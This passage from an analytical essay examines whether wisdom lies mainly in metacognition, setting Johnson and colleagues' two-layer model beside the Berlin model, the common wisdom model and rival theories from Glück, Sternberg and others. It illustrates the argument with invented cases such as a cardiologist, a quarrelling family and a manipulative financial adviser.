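### Memory and environment as the selector

A person needs less control if her situation leaves her few options. Todd and Gigerenzer use the term "ecological rationality" for making good decisions with simple mental mechanisms that exploit the structure of the environment. On this view, a heuristic is good or bad only for a particular setting, so it matters a great deal that people use the right one in each setting. Marewski observed in his 2009 dissertation, *Ecologically rational strategy selection*, that researchers knew relatively little about how people do this.

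Marewski and Schooler (2011), in *Cognitive niches*, proposed that memory and the environment do much of the selecting. Together they give each strategy a cognitive niche, a limited range of situations in which a person can apply it at all. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger. What she can do depends on what comes to mind:

| What she remembers | Strategy she can apply |
|---|---|
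| She recognises only one city | Recognition heuristic: pick that city |
| She recognises both, one noticeably faster | Fluency heuristic: pick the faster one |
| She recalls facts about the cities, such as which has an airport | A strategy that uses facts, such as take-the-best |

Her memory reflects the environment, because people hear about large cities more often than small ones. Link and Marewski, in *The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies*, used this connection to map the niches of strategies that rely on facts. They predicted how likely people are to retrieve a fact, and how long it takes them, from how often objects and facts occur on the internet, alone and together.

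Other experiments confirm that relying on memory narrows the strategies people use. Bröder and Schiffer had participants learn details about the suspects in an invented criminal case and then judge from memory which of two was more likely to be guilty. People used take-the-best much more often in such tasks than in tasks that showed the information on a screen. Retrieving facts seems to take effort, so people stop after the first useful one.

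But niches overlap. Someone who recognises only one city may also know several facts about it, and can then use either recognition or those facts. Pachur, Bröder and Marewski set up conditions ideal for the recognition heuristic, and further knowledge still affected the decisions of half their participants. Marewski's dissertation also includes experiments on accuracy, effort and time as determinants of strategy selection. These factors could not affect the choice if only one strategy were ever available.

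The maxims people bring to intractable problems have especially wide niches. Daphne can easily recall both "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts", and both apply to her patient. Memory and environment probably account for most of the selection between strategies in tasks like comparing cities, where strategies need particular inputs, but for much less of it in the cases that interest wisdom researchers.

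### Experts who recognise what to do

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire, about difficult incidents they had handled. The commanders said they had seldom compared options. They had recognised a familiar type of situation, and a suitable action had come to mind with it.

Klein built his recognition-primed decision model on these interviews. When a commander recognises a type of situation, he knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what action is typical. If the case is simple, he takes that action. If he is unsure, he first imagines carrying it out and looks for what might go wrong. He goes ahead if the action seems good enough, adjusts it if it has a fixable flaw, and otherwise turns to the next one that comes to mind. *Cognitive processes, models and metaphors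 in decision research* (Newell and Bröder, 2008) likewise describes people solving well-practised tasks by retrieving solutions from memory.

If experts work like this, they seem to manage without a controller. But the interviews were about actions, such as whether to send a crew inside, not about ways of thinking. A commander who never compares two actions may still rely on recognition at one fire and on a written procedure at another. Spehn and Reder concluded that people mostly select strategies unconsciously, so he might be unable to report such a switch. Interviews after the event are good evidence of what commanders noticed and remember, but they could easily miss other processes.

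Klein's model also contains a good deal of metacognition. Imagining an action to find its flaws is what Johnson and colleagues call outcome monitoring. A commander who notices that a fire is not behaving as expected, and so doubts that he has understood it, is monitoring his own recognition. The model leaves out the side-by-side comparison of strategies, which is only one of the functions Johnson and colleagues assign to the metacognitive level.

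Recognition also requires a familiar type of situation, but the patient's case is unfamiliar to Daphne. If she acted on the nearest familiar pattern, she could be confidently wrong.

### Regulation without a separate mechanism

Johnson and colleagues' definitions of object-level and metacognitive strategies do not require two mechanisms. A person who accumulates evidence produces an answer by adding it up, and regulates that process by raising or lowering her threshold, which is the amount of evidence she needs before she answers. These are different acts, because she can add up the evidence correctly even when her threshold is badly set. The definitions would need rewording, though, if a person had only one strategy and managed its settings.

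A functional distinction should still affect what people do, or it would be only a difference in wording. The best evidence that it does is an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, reviewed by Bröder and Newell. Participants chose between investments in a setting where take-the-best paid slightly better than using all the information. Half of them also had to count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits. Take-the-best was the strategy of 60% of those who didn't have to count but only 26% of those who did, and the rest of the counting group used strategies that combine more information.

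The distracted group did not move towards the simpler strategy, as it should have if carrying out a strategy were the hard part. Bröder and Newell infer that the counting task left people able to combine information but impaired their ability to work out which strategy worked better. In related experiments, people who used take-the-best where it worked well were also slightly more intelligent on average. A supporter of the spanner model could say that distracted people failed to learn to lower their thresholds. On either account, the distraction impaired how people regulated their decision-making, but not their ability to produce answers.

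The evidence for this pattern is limited to tasks with at most three options and six cues, with all the information on the screen. When participants had to work from memory, demanding secondary tasks had the opposite effect and made take-the-best more common, probably because retrieval had become the hard part.

Forst and Glöckner's single-process model also includes regulation. Its network settles in the same way whether or not a person deliberates. Deliberation mainly monitors and adjusts the information that enters the network, for example by double-checking a first interpretation. This resembles the input-seeking and outcome-monitoring that Johnson and colleagues describe.

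Johnson and colleagues claim more about the origins of the two levels than the functional distinction supports. In a diagram, they attribute object-level strategies to cultural evolution and experience, and perspectival metacognition to evolved mechanisms. But a threshold that someone has learned through reward regulates her thinking even though it comes from experience. To show that the two levels have separate origins, researchers would need evidence about how each develops, and experiments on investment choices do not provide it.

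## Metacognition for problems without a right answer

In the experiments on investments and sorting, researchers could count how often people picked the better strategy, but nobody can do that for the advice Willa gives her quarrelling children. For cases like hers, wisdom researchers emphasise perspectival metacognition, which includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, coordinating viewpoints, adapting to the context and balancing the interests of everyone involved.

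### Accuracy and clarity

Johnson and colleagues separate perspectival metacognition from metacognition aimed at accuracy, such as monitoring one's memory or checking one's reasoning for errors. Psychologists can score the second kind against known answers. A student who says she is 80% sure of each of ten answers is well calibrated if eight are right and overconfident if only five are. A student who knows much less can be just as well calibrated, for instance if she says she is 30% sure of each answer and gets three right. Researchers can therefore measure how well someone judges her performance separately from how well she performs, and some of their methods work even with animals.

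Perspectival metacognition is for problems in which people hold partly incompatible standpoints and none is simply right or wrong. According to Johnson and colleagues, the goal of reasoning shifts from finding a single correct answer to "maximal situational clarity", which a person reaches by evaluating and coordinating competing interpretations. Willa might first think her children are arguing about an unpaid loan, then discover that for her daughter the argument is about who looked after their father. She now understands the quarrel better, though there is still no single correct way to divide the money.

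The two kinds of metacognition overlap more than this contrast suggests. A problem can lack a usable right answer because none exists, as in Willa's case, or because the answer cannot be checked when the decision has to be made, as in Daphne's. Daphne's patient has a particular condition, which a later test may reveal, so her judgment that she does not understand the symptoms could in principle be scored like the student's confidence. Intellectual humility, which Johnson and colleagues define as awareness of what one does or does not know, therefore belongs to both kinds.

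### The Berlin model

The psychologist Paul Baltes and his team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began to study wisdom experimentally in the 1980s. They asked people to think aloud about invented dilemmas. In one example from Knowable Magazine, participants were asked how they would advise a 15-year-old girl who wanted to get married immediately. Because the dilemmas had no correct answer, the team scored each response from 0 to 7 on five criteria.

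Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. Two of their criteria would apply to any expertise. One is rich factual knowledge, in this case about human nature, relationships and how lives develop. The other is rich procedural knowledge, which includes heuristics for giving advice, weighing life goals and handling conflicts. Baltes and Staudinger consider the other three, the "metacriteria", specific to wisdom:

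- **Lifespan contextualism** means seeing a problem in the context of a person's family, work, culture and historical period, and of her past and future.
- **Relativism of values and life priorities** means acknowledging and tolerating different values. It stops short of full relativism, because wisdom also includes a concern for virtue and the common good.
- **Recognition and management of uncertainty** means accepting that people see only part of reality and cannot fully know the future, and having ways to deal with this.

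Someone who says only that 15 is too young to marry would presumably do poorly on the metacriteria. A better response might ask what is customary in the girl's community, what she hopes marriage will change, and what made it urgent. Baltes and Staudinger report that many people can learn to score responses with high agreement. That makes the scores reliable, but raters who agree could still share a mistaken idea of wisdom.

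The model has an early version of the division into two layers. Its procedural knowledge consists largely of what Johnson and colleagues would call object-level strategies, and its metacriteria describe considerations that affect how a person should use them. Baltes and Staudinger also characterise wisdom as a "metaheuristic" that organises and directs a person's knowledge toward excellence in mind and virtue. But their metacriteria are features of what people know and say, not processes that act on strategies. The model's procedural knowledge also includes back-up strategies for when life does not go as expected, and knowing when to switch to one is already a form of control.

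### The common wisdom model

By 2019 psychologists had several competing theories of wisdom and often used the same words for different things. A group of them met in Toronto that July to look for common ground. They also surveyed a larger number of researchers, partly with open-ended questions that let respondents describe wisdom in their own terms. Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and other members of the group derived the common wisdom model from this work and presented it in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). The model defines wisdom as the morally grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving.

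Moral grounding here means aspiring to balance one's own interests with those of others, to pursue the truth, and to feel part of a shared humanity. The four main features of the metacognitive part are considering different perspectives, seeking a balance between divergent interests, appreciating the broader context, and intellectual humility. Balancing interests appears in both parts, so under this model it is unclear whether someone who does it is showing good metacognition or good morals.

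In a podcast interview, *The Science of Wisdom with Igor Grossmann* (2020), Grossmann said he considers these features metacognitive because they guide a person's thinking in a situation. He gave the example of someone whose partner has just confessed to cheating. Her first impulse may be to leave at once. If she used perspectival metacognition, she would stop to ask what she really knows about what happened, how someone else would see it, and what was going on in the relationship at the time. She might still leave after considering these questions.

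In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, one of nine critical commentaries on the model, Glück (2020) agrees that morally grounded perspectival metacognition is at the core of wisdom. But she calls the model a "common-denominator model" because it keeps only what most of the surveyed researchers agreed on. She compares it with a 2010 survey in which 30 experts rated 47 characteristics from 1 to 9 for importance to wisdom. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge scored highest (8.8), but empathy (8.3) and emotional regulation (8.0) also scored highly, and the common model has no component for either.

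Glück says that she could probably respond to a difficult life problem in a way that raters would score as wise, but that in her own life she sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. She therefore regards the model as one of wise reasoning, not wise behaviour. Grossmann said in the interview that emotions can help or hinder wisdom without being part of it. Even if he is right about the definition, an account of metacognitive control has to explain why people who have the right strategies fail to use them when they are angry.

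### Folk theories and the features that regulate them

In their 2026 review, Grossmann and Weststrate give culture a larger role than the Berlin model does. In the Berlin model, strategies are part of an expert's knowledge. Grossmann and Weststrate trace them to a culture's folk theories and say that perspectival metacognition regulates their use.

Publications differ on which features do the regulating. The review's definition includes tracking uncertainty and change, which recalls the third Berlin metacriterion. *Wisdom to give*, a study of 13,500 people in nine countries, defines perspectival metacognition as a reflective style of reasoning characterised by intellectual humility, open-mindedness and self-transcendence beyond immediate concerns. Humility and openness to other views recur across publications, but researchers who vary the other features may be measuring slightly different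 things under the same name. In *Wisdom Reconsidered*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues tested whether such features form a single trait.

### Three processes and six strategies

Johnson and colleagues offer the most detailed account of what the regulation consists of. They start with three things that can go wrong with an object-level strategy and assign a metacognitive process to each:

- A strategy may lack the information it depends on. An **input-seeking process** finds it, as when Ron, the political consultant, checks whether he has the relevant facts for his scenarios and fills the gaps.
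- Strategies may give conflicting advice, like "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". A **conflict resolution process** selects the best one for the situation.
- A strategy may break down in unfavourable conditions. An **outcome-monitoring process** checks whether its result is plausible. Willa usually advises compromise, but she would question this advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

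Willa can only check her advice against her other beliefs, for example that nobody should profit from exploiting a sibling. With this kind of outcome monitoring, she can catch advice that conflicts with those beliefs but will miss bad advice that fits them.

The article also lists six metacognitive strategies that contribute to these processes. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Strategy | What it involves | Example |
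|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Awareness of what one does and does not know | Willa admits that she has heard only her daughter's side |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering the different ways a situation could unfold | Ron considers a low turnout as well as a high one |
| Context adaptability | Identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others | The shopkeeper asks whether this winter resembles the last |
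| Epistemic deference | Willingness to defer to others' expertise | The couple accept a doctor's estimate of a medical risk |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on multiple perspectives | Willa asks her son how the argument began |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and integrating conflicting interests | Willa looks for an arrangement both children could accept |

Johnson and colleagues describe humility, scenario flexibility and context adaptability as primarily epistemic (concerned with knowledge) and say the others have a social dimension. Perspective seeking is important for finding inputs, context adaptability for resolving conflicts, and viewpoint balancing for monitoring outcomes. The strategies also work together, and one can contribute to several processes. For example, when Willa asks her son how the argument began, she gains information, but his reply may also make her doubt the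 advice she was about to give.

### Daphne's case step by step

Johnson and colleagues use Daphne, the cardiologist, to show four of these strategies in sequence. She first shows intellectual humility by recognising that she does not understand her patient's symptoms and that her existing strategies are therefore inappropriate. Her next step, perspective seeking, is to call on her junior colleague, which makes relying on him a possible new strategy. Before adopting it, she uses context adaptability to consider whether anything unusual about the patient's situation limits the relevance of his expertise. Once satisfied, she adopts his view, which is epistemic deference.

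If Daphne had deferred to her colleague before considering whether his expertise applied, she would simply have been following the maxim "trust knowledgeable experts", with all its weaknesses. If he had treated the patient only before a major operation that changed how the patient's heart works, the same check should have made Daphne hesitate to accept his view and perhaps look for someone else. Good metacognition can therefore lead her to defer or to refuse, so deferring is not in itself a sign of wisdom.

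The later steps also depend on the first. If Daphne had felt sure of her diagnosis, she would not have called her colleague, and her skill in seeking and weighing other views would not have helped her.

The example ends when Daphne accepts her colleague's view, but she would still need metacognition afterward. If the patient got worse under the treatment he suggested, outcome monitoring should lead her to reopen the question. She may also have more than two opinions to reconcile, since Johnson and colleagues mention that she uses risk-scoring algorithms to inform her clinical decisions.

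### Whether the layers differ in content or in role

Daphne's final step shows a problem with the boundary between the layers. Johnson and colleagues count "trust knowledgeable experts" as an object-level strategy and epistemic deference as a metacognitive one, but both mean accepting the view of someone who knows more. They also list deference to elders among the heuristics that cultures pass on.

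Most of the other metacognitive strategies also have object-level counterparts. Johnson and colleagues describe putting oneself in another person's shoes as an object-level strategy for social understanding, but it is also an obvious way to seek another perspective. Narrative thinking, another object-level strategy, means building a causal story of a situation to explain it or predict what follows. Their example is Ron's worst-case scenarios, and imagining such scenarios is surely part of scenario flexibility. Narrative thinking also relies on analogies, which require the same comparison between situations as context adaptability. "Split the difference" is a rule of thumb for balancing viewpoints. The list would be poorly designed if the two layers were supposed to contain different ideas.

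Their definitions, however, distinguish strategies that produce an answer from those that manage other strategies, and the same maxim can do both. Suppose Daphne's colleague thinks the patient has an inflamed heart muscle, and she accepts this because she follows the maxim "trust experts." Here the maxim gives her an answer about the patient. Now suppose her own reading conflicts with a risk score. She asks a statistician whether the score is reliable for patients like this one, and ignores the score when he says no. This time she trusts an expert about which method to use.

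"Consult someone who disagrees" is harder to classify. A manager could learn it as a rule of thumb and apply it before approving any plan. The rule gets her an objection to consider but does not tell her whether to approve the plan. That makes it a way of seeking inputs, and so metacognitive under Johnson and colleagues' definition, even when she follows it out of habit. If her problem were whom to invite to a meeting, the same rule would produce an answer and count as object-level. Whether a strategy is object-level or metacognitive therefore depends on the problem the person is trying to solve, not on whether the strategy is a rule of thumb.

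Culture can supply both reasoning strategies and rules for regulating them. *Metajudgment* reviews research in several societies on the folk standards that guide how people select and apply reasoning strategies, such as beliefs about when to rely on intuition and when to deliberate. A parent who teaches a child to trust her intuition about people but to calculate when money is involved is passing on a rule for selecting strategies. The published version of Grossmann and Weststrate's review adds standards of judgment to the folk theories listed in the preprint. Folk theories then include both strategies and standards for regulating them, so the distinction between object-level strategies and metacognitive control cannot be the distinction between what people learn from their culture and what they do with it.

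Some examples of perspectival metacognition may not involve managing a strategy at all. In *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, Lees and Young (2020) criticise a dilemma from the common wisdom model paper. A traveller has to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding but can only board the train by stealing a ticket from a distracted, wealthy-looking passenger. An unwise person would only apply the rule that stealing is wrong, whereas a wiser one would also consider loyalty to the friend. Lees and Young reply that this is just weighing options, which someone choosing between tasty and healthy food in a fast-food restaurant also does, without necessarily thinking about her own thoughts.

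Lees and Young also object that the model restricts perspectival metacognition to thinking about oneself and excludes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They want to include it because the traveller most likely realises that loyalty is at stake by imagining how his friend would react. Including it would make the model a better description of wise people, but would also blur the boundary further. In Nelson and Narens's framework, the meta level contains a model of the person's own object level. A guess about a friend's disappointment is about someone else's mind, so it could simply be another fact for the traveller to weigh.

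Aristotelian philosophers would be more inclined to call such weighing metacognitive. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, describe practical wisdom as a "meta-virtue" that arbitrates when virtues such as mercy and justice conflict. They argue that people can only integrate the virtues metacognitively, by reflecting on and evaluating their own thoughts, emotions and actions. The traveller would meet this description if he asked whether he was applying his rule against stealing too rigidly, but not if he merely compared how bad theft and disloyalty would be. Lees and Young are right about the dilemma as it stands, because it doesn't require the traveller to think about his rule.

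The layers therefore differ mainly in role, although a strategy's content can limit which role it plays. Intellectual humility is the clearest example. Knowing that she does not understand the patient's symptoms can only affect how much Daphne relies on her other strategies. She cannot use it to work out what is wrong with the patient.

A strategy can also fill the metacognitive role badly. Two doctors who both say "I would ask a colleague" may be doing different things, and changing the case would help to tell them apart. If the only colleague on duty had never met the patient, a doctor following a fixed rule would ask him anyway, while one who managed her strategies well would try to reach someone who knew the patient's history.

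## The argument for locating wisdom in metacognition

The claim that wisdom lies mainly in metacognition can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own kind of support:

| Claim | Meaning | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Being wise consists mostly in managing one's strategies well | A definition that fits the people and decisions generally considered wise |
| Difference | Some people are wiser than others mostly because they manage their strategies better | Measurements of both layers in the same people |
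| Transfer | Skill in managing strategies carries over from one area of life to another, while the strategies themselves do not | The same people's performance in several areas |
| Shortfall | A particular person or system lacks metacognition more than anything else | A diagnosis of that person or system |

The definition claim, that wisdom consists mostly of metacognition, is easy to confuse with the difference claim, that metacognition explains most of the difference in wisdom between people. A rectangle needs both length and width to have any area, so neither contributes more. But among rectangles of nearly the same width, most of the difference in area comes from length. Similarly, a person with no maxims, stories or methods would have nothing to manage, and a person who picked among them at random would benefit much less from them. It may therefore be pointless to ask which layer makes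 up more of wisdom.

We can still ask which layer explains why one person is wiser than another, but the answer depends on whom we compare. Cardiologists who trained together know roughly the same medicine, so differences in their judgment may come largely from how they use it. Most of the difference between Daphne and a first-year medical student comes from knowledge.

Johnson and colleagues make only part of the definition claim. They count both layers as parts of wisdom and say that metacognition is central but not the whole of it. They lean towards the transfer claim, describing metacognitive abilities as fundamental in any context and wise heuristics as often specific to one domain. This difference is one reason they suspect that metacognition is mostly innate. On differences between people, they say only that perspectival metacognition varies and that most people show some of it, for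 example when planning ahead.

The article makes the shortfall claim most directly, and applies it to AI. It calls perspectival metacognition "the current weak link for wise AI", based on the smaller amount of research on it. This inference is weak, because an ability can be adequate even if few people have studied it, although the article also lists specific failures. *How to make wise AI systems*, the University of Waterloo's statement about the article, describes a wider gap, in which AI systems lack the full range of strategies that people use under uncertainty. That could include missing heuristics as well as poor management of them.

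*Cultivating wisdom through metacognition*, by Igor Grossmann and Samuel Johnson, makes the practical claim that cultivating metacognition is key to dealing with ill-defined problems and transformative decisions. This is closest to the shortfall claim, since training in metacognition would do little for someone who already manages her strategies well, or who goes wrong because she doesn't know enough. Grossmann and Johnson say that metacognition is "not a cure-all".

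### The steps of the argument

Johnson and colleagues do not number their steps, but their case comes to this:

1. Wisdom serves to handle intractable problems.
2. No object-level strategy suits all of these problems, and strategies often conflict.
3. Something must therefore select among the strategies and check their results.
4. Theories of wisdom converge on metacognitive skills.

Conclusion: wisdom lies mainly in metacognition.

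Steps 1 to 3 argue from the work that wisdom has to do, while step 4 appeals to agreement among experts.

### Whether wisdom is for intractable problems

Johnson and colleagues write that people would not need wisdom if they lived in a textbook, where every problem has a correct answer and the information needed to find it is available. In a symposium (Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari, 2026), Judith Glück, who has a rival theory of wisdom, gives a similar description of the problems that require it. She says these problems typically involve people with different goals or values, have no single best solution that anyone could derive by logic, and have uncertain outcomes. She adds that many also involve strong emotions.

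Daphne's case doesn't fit this description well. Her patient has a particular condition, her colleague knows the history, and asking him takes one conversation. Few people would call a problem intractable if a doctor can make progress on it by putting her pride aside.

Johnson and colleagues can reply that the case was far outside Daphne's experience until she asked, so it was intractable for her at that point. With this reply, the example still fits, but what she did looks ordinary. An accountant who notices a missing receipt and phones the client is also monitoring her work and seeking an input, and nobody would call the tax return intractable. Since metacognition is useful for all kinds of problems, the argument's first step does not lead to metacognition in particular. Willa is a better example, because no further information would tell her how much money a good relationship between siblings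 is worth.

Some wise acts don't solve an intractable problem. In the symposium, Michel Ferrari distinguishes three uses of wisdom: staying steady where most people would make their lives worse, recovering from adversity, and living as fully as possible. His example of the first is the maxim "love your enemy". Someone who forgives her brother after ten years may have known all along that she should, but found it hard to do. Glück also notes that some researchers define wisdom in terms of how to live a good life rather than a type of problem. If they are right, the first step of the argument describes only one function of wisdom, and the argument applies to wise decision-making but not to wisdom as a whole.

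### Why a necessary selector need not be the larger part

The second step is easy to accept because many proverbs contradict each other, but people can reduce the conflict by learning when each proverb applies. Someone might learn to look before she leaps if she can't undo the leap, and not to hesitate if the chance will soon be gone. She then needs less judgment to choose between the two proverbs, because her object-level strategies have improved. Nobody could learn conditions for every possible case, so people will always have to do some selecting, but they have less to do when their strategies are better.

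The third step shows only that people need regulation of some kind, because a learned habit or a threshold can do the selecting. It does not show that they need intellectual humility or perspective seeking.

Even if all regulation were wise metacognition, it might still not be the larger part of wisdom. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are routine and half are unusual, and for each patient she can trust her own judgment or ask a colleague. The table gives three doctors' chances of reaching the right diagnosis, using invented numbers.

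| | Own judgment (routine / unusual) | Colleague (routine / unusual) | Choosing at random | Always choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80% / 40% | 50% / 60% | 57.5% | 70% |
| Doctor B | 95% / 55% | 65% / 75% | 72.5% | 85% |
| Doctor C | 95% / 15% | 15% / 95% | 55% | 95% |

Doctor A gains 12.5 percentage points in accuracy if she always selects the better strategy. But each of Doctor B's strategies is right 15 points more often than Doctor A's, so Doctor B would do better choosing between hers by coin toss than Doctor A does with perfect selection. Doctor C gains 40 points from perfect selection because each of her strategies is excellent for one kind of patient and terrible for the other.

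The argument therefore also needs the premise that the strategies people use on intractable problems are like Doctor C's, good in some cases and bad in others. Conflicting proverbs make this plausible, but it is hard to confirm because nobody can fill in such a table for Willa.

*A Dual Process Theory Perspective on the Role of Radical Uncertainty*, a commentary on Grossmann and Johnson's paper by a decision scientist at the business school INSEAD, distinguishes four sources of good decisions. They are the accuracy of a person's baseline strategies, her ability to detect errors, her knowledge of rules, and her ability to apply them. In Daphne's case, these might be how often her first reading of a patient is right, whether she notices when it is wrong, whether she knows how to interpret a risk score, and whether she interprets it correctly. Only error detection is plainly metacognitive, though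 deciding to use a rule also involves control. A person could therefore make considerably better decisions without getting better at metacognition.

The commentary also considers how radical uncertainty affects each of the four. Error detection seems especially vulnerable, because people facing intractable problems often lack the feedback that would teach them to recognise their mistakes. Willa may therefore lack a good check on her strategies when she needs one.

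Error detection also draws on object-level knowledge. Daphne can see that the symptoms do not fit because she knows which symptoms usually do. A first-year student with the same humility might not notice the mismatch.

### What agreement among researchers can show

Johnson and colleagues say that theories of wisdom converge on context sensitivity, intellectual humility, balancing interests and integrating perspectives. They cite models that combine earlier theories, as well as a model based on a survey of wisdom researchers. If scholars using different methods had reached the same list independently, that would be good evidence that the list captures something real.

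But the scholars may not be very independent of one another. In a survey of wisdom researchers from the University of Waterloo (2021), 62 respondents were professors and 73 were postdocs or students. The fields they named most often were social psychology (41%), moral psychology (30%) and personality psychology (25%). Many people in such a group will have read the same articles and used the same measures, and students may have learned their definition of wisdom from the professors, so they could agree because they share a definition.

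Opinion on whether wisdom requires moral commitments seems to vary by discipline. According to *The moral blueprint is not necessary for STEM wisdom* (Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann, 2025), some philosophers and education scientists hold that it does, while social psychologists and cognitive scientists treat moral behaviour as something that reinforces wise judgment or results from it. Survey results on this question could therefore depend on which departments the researchers contacted.

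Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most of the theories also treat concern for others and the common good as central. In the symposium, Robert Sternberg compares his own theory with six others and finds care for others, morality or a move beyond self-interest in four of them. He calls a component metacognitive in only one, though others include recognising uncertainty or the limits of one's knowledge, which Johnson and colleagues would also count as metacognition. If agreement among theories shows that metacognition belongs to wisdom, it also shows that concern for others does.

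Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, agree that psychological models of wisdom have a lot in common. They also report that findings depend considerably on how researchers define and measure wisdom. The overlap between models is therefore decent evidence that metacognition is part of wisdom, but not that it is the main part, since the models could all include metacognition without ranking it first.

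### Wisdom as knowledge of life

The Berlin researchers see wisdom as a form of expertise, so in their view someone who knows little about life cannot be wise, however carefully she thinks. Sternberg came to a similar view after making a mistake. In his late twenties, he advised one of his first graduate students to take the most prestigious job on offer instead of the one that fit best. The student ended up in a prestigious job where he was a misfit, and Sternberg says he had not realized how much he himself did not know.

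A supporter of metacognition could cite this story as evidence, since Sternberg might have sent the student to someone more experienced if he had recognised his own ignorance. But he could not have worked out which job was better through humility alone, and the experienced colleague could have helped only by knowing more about careers. Metacognition can lead an ignorant person to an expert, provided that one exists and the ignorant person can recognise them.

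An adviser who knows a profession well may still give confident advice based on how it worked thirty years ago. When circumstances change, knowing a lot can make a person slower to notice that her knowledge is out of date, so she has more need to monitor her own thinking. Good advice in such cases requires both knowledge and monitoring, and which one people most need to improve probably depends on their age and experience.

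Domain knowledge is a bigger problem for the transfer claim. Sternberg denies that there is a general wisdom comparable to general intelligence, the ability that supposedly contributes to almost every mental task. He argues that wisdom depends too much on knowledge of the particular domain, including tacit knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how a company really works. People can be wise in their personal lives and foolish at work, or wise only when they are relaxed.

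Sternberg thinks the components of wisdom are relevant everywhere and only their application varies. A weaker transfer claim fits this view. Daphne might take the habit of asking what she doesn't know from the hospital to a family quarrel, but in the quarrel she may not know whom to ask. *Wisdom Reconsidered* presents wisdom as a dynamic, context-sensitive process rather than a fixed trait, which is another reason not to expect wise metacognition to carry over unchanged. This view also complicates the difference claim, because someone wiser than her neighbour on one occasion may be less wise on another.

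### Wisdom as emotion regulation and concern for others

Glück and Weststrate call their theory the "elephant model", after the parable in which blind men each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about what it is. As Glück describes it in the symposium, a person needs six qualities to resolve problems that require wisdom:

- an exploratory orientation, which includes openness and a willingness to learn
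- concern for others and the world at large
- the ability to understand and regulate emotions, both her own and other people's
- broad and deep knowledge about life, people and herself
- metacognitive awareness of the limits of her knowledge
- willingness and ability to reflect on herself

The first three qualities help a person stay in a state of mind in which she can use the other three. Suppose Willa's son accuses her of always having favoured his sister. Willa may know that she has heard only one side, but if she is hurt and angry she may not act on that knowledge. Teaching her more about intellectual humility would not solve her problem. Calm and good will would not be enough either if she did not understand how families quarrel.

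Glück adds that the importance of each quality varies with the problem. A personal relationship problem may require more emotion regulation, and a large policy problem more openness and perspective-taking. If so, whether the difference claim holds depends on the problem. Metacognition might explain most of the difference in wisdom between two policy advisers but much less of the difference between two parents.

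Grossmann and Johnson could reply that Willa is exercising metacognition when she calms herself before answering her son, because they define metacognition as the ability to reflect on and regulate one's thoughts, goals and emotions. But this definition is much wider than that of Johnson and colleagues, for whom metacognitive strategies manage other strategies. Widening the definition makes it easier to say that wisdom is mainly metacognition, but makes the claim less informative about which skills matter. Anyone who wanted to help Willa would still have to find out whether she needs practice in staying calm or in questioning her own view.

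### The skilled manipulator

The remaining rival theories include a moral element in wisdom. Leon, an invented financial adviser, persuades lonely retired people to put their savings into bad funds that pay him a high commission. He monitors his own thinking very well. He knows what he hasn't yet found out about a client, asks her friends about her, imagines how a meeting could go wrong, and notices when a pitch that worked on one widow would alarm another. When unsure what the law allows, he defers to a lawyer.

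Leon shows five of the six metacognitive strategies that Johnson and colleagues list. The sixth, viewpoint balancing, means recognising and integrating conflicting interests. He recognises his client's interests, since he has to know what she wants in order to exploit it. He also integrates them if that means only taking them into account, but not if it means giving them weight for her sake. On the second reading, the list includes a moral requirement as well as a cognitive skill.

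Rival theories exclude Leon more directly. Monika Ardelt's three-dimensional model, as Sternberg summarises it, combines reflection, a desire to understand life deeply, and love and care for others. Leon lacks that love and care. In Sternberg's balance theory of 1998, as Kristjánsson and colleagues describe it, wisdom means applying tacit knowledge, guided by values, to achieve a common good. A wise person balances her own interests, other people's, and those of the wider world. Leon has plenty of tacit knowledge but uses it only for himself.

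Sternberg's more recent "tree of philosophy" theory has seven branches with at least 25 elements. Metacognitive awareness is one element of the branch on knowledge, while a whole branch concerns ethics. Several other elements, such as seeking relevant knowledge and using varied perspectives, resemble strategies on Johnson and colleagues' list, so metacognition is a larger part of the theory than the one element named for it. But someone could have all of these elements and still treat people inhumanely, which is unwise under the theory.

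A defender of metacognition could consistently accept that Leon is both wise and wicked, but most people don't use the word "wise" that way. She could instead use Grossmann and Johnson's wider definition to argue that Leon's metacognition is incomplete, because he regulates his thoughts without examining his goals. That criticism is fair if Leon has never asked himself whether he wants to live by cheating people, but it doesn't apply if he has thought about it honestly and decided that he does.

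### Whether self-interest leads to the common good

Johnson and colleagues suggest another way to connect metacognition with morality. When people deal with the same partners repeatedly, or when third parties care about their reputation, prioritising the common good may be the most effective way to handle life's difficulties, even from a selfish standpoint. If this is right, Leon is making a mistake, and with better metacognition he would recognise it.

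Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann support the idea with the Folk Theorem, a result in game theory about people who interact repeatedly. Suppose Leon earns 3 in each year that he deals honestly with a client and 5 in a year that he cheats her. If she discovers the fraud, he earns only 1 a year from then on, because he has to replace her with worse business. Each year there is a probability *δ* that he will still be working the next year. If she always discovers the fraud at the end of the year, then

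honest dealing earns 3 ÷ (1 − *δ*)

cheating earns 5 + *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

With *δ* = 0.9, honest dealing earns 30 in total and cheating earns 14. Honesty earns at least as much as cheating whenever *δ* is 0.5 or more. Leon therefore doesn't need a moral motive to be honest if he can see past this year's commission.

But Leon's clients may not discover the fraud. Let *q* be the probability each year that a client does. If Leon keeps cheating until she finds out, then

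cheating earns (5 + *δq* ÷ (1 − *δ*)) ÷ (1 − *δ*(1 − *q*))

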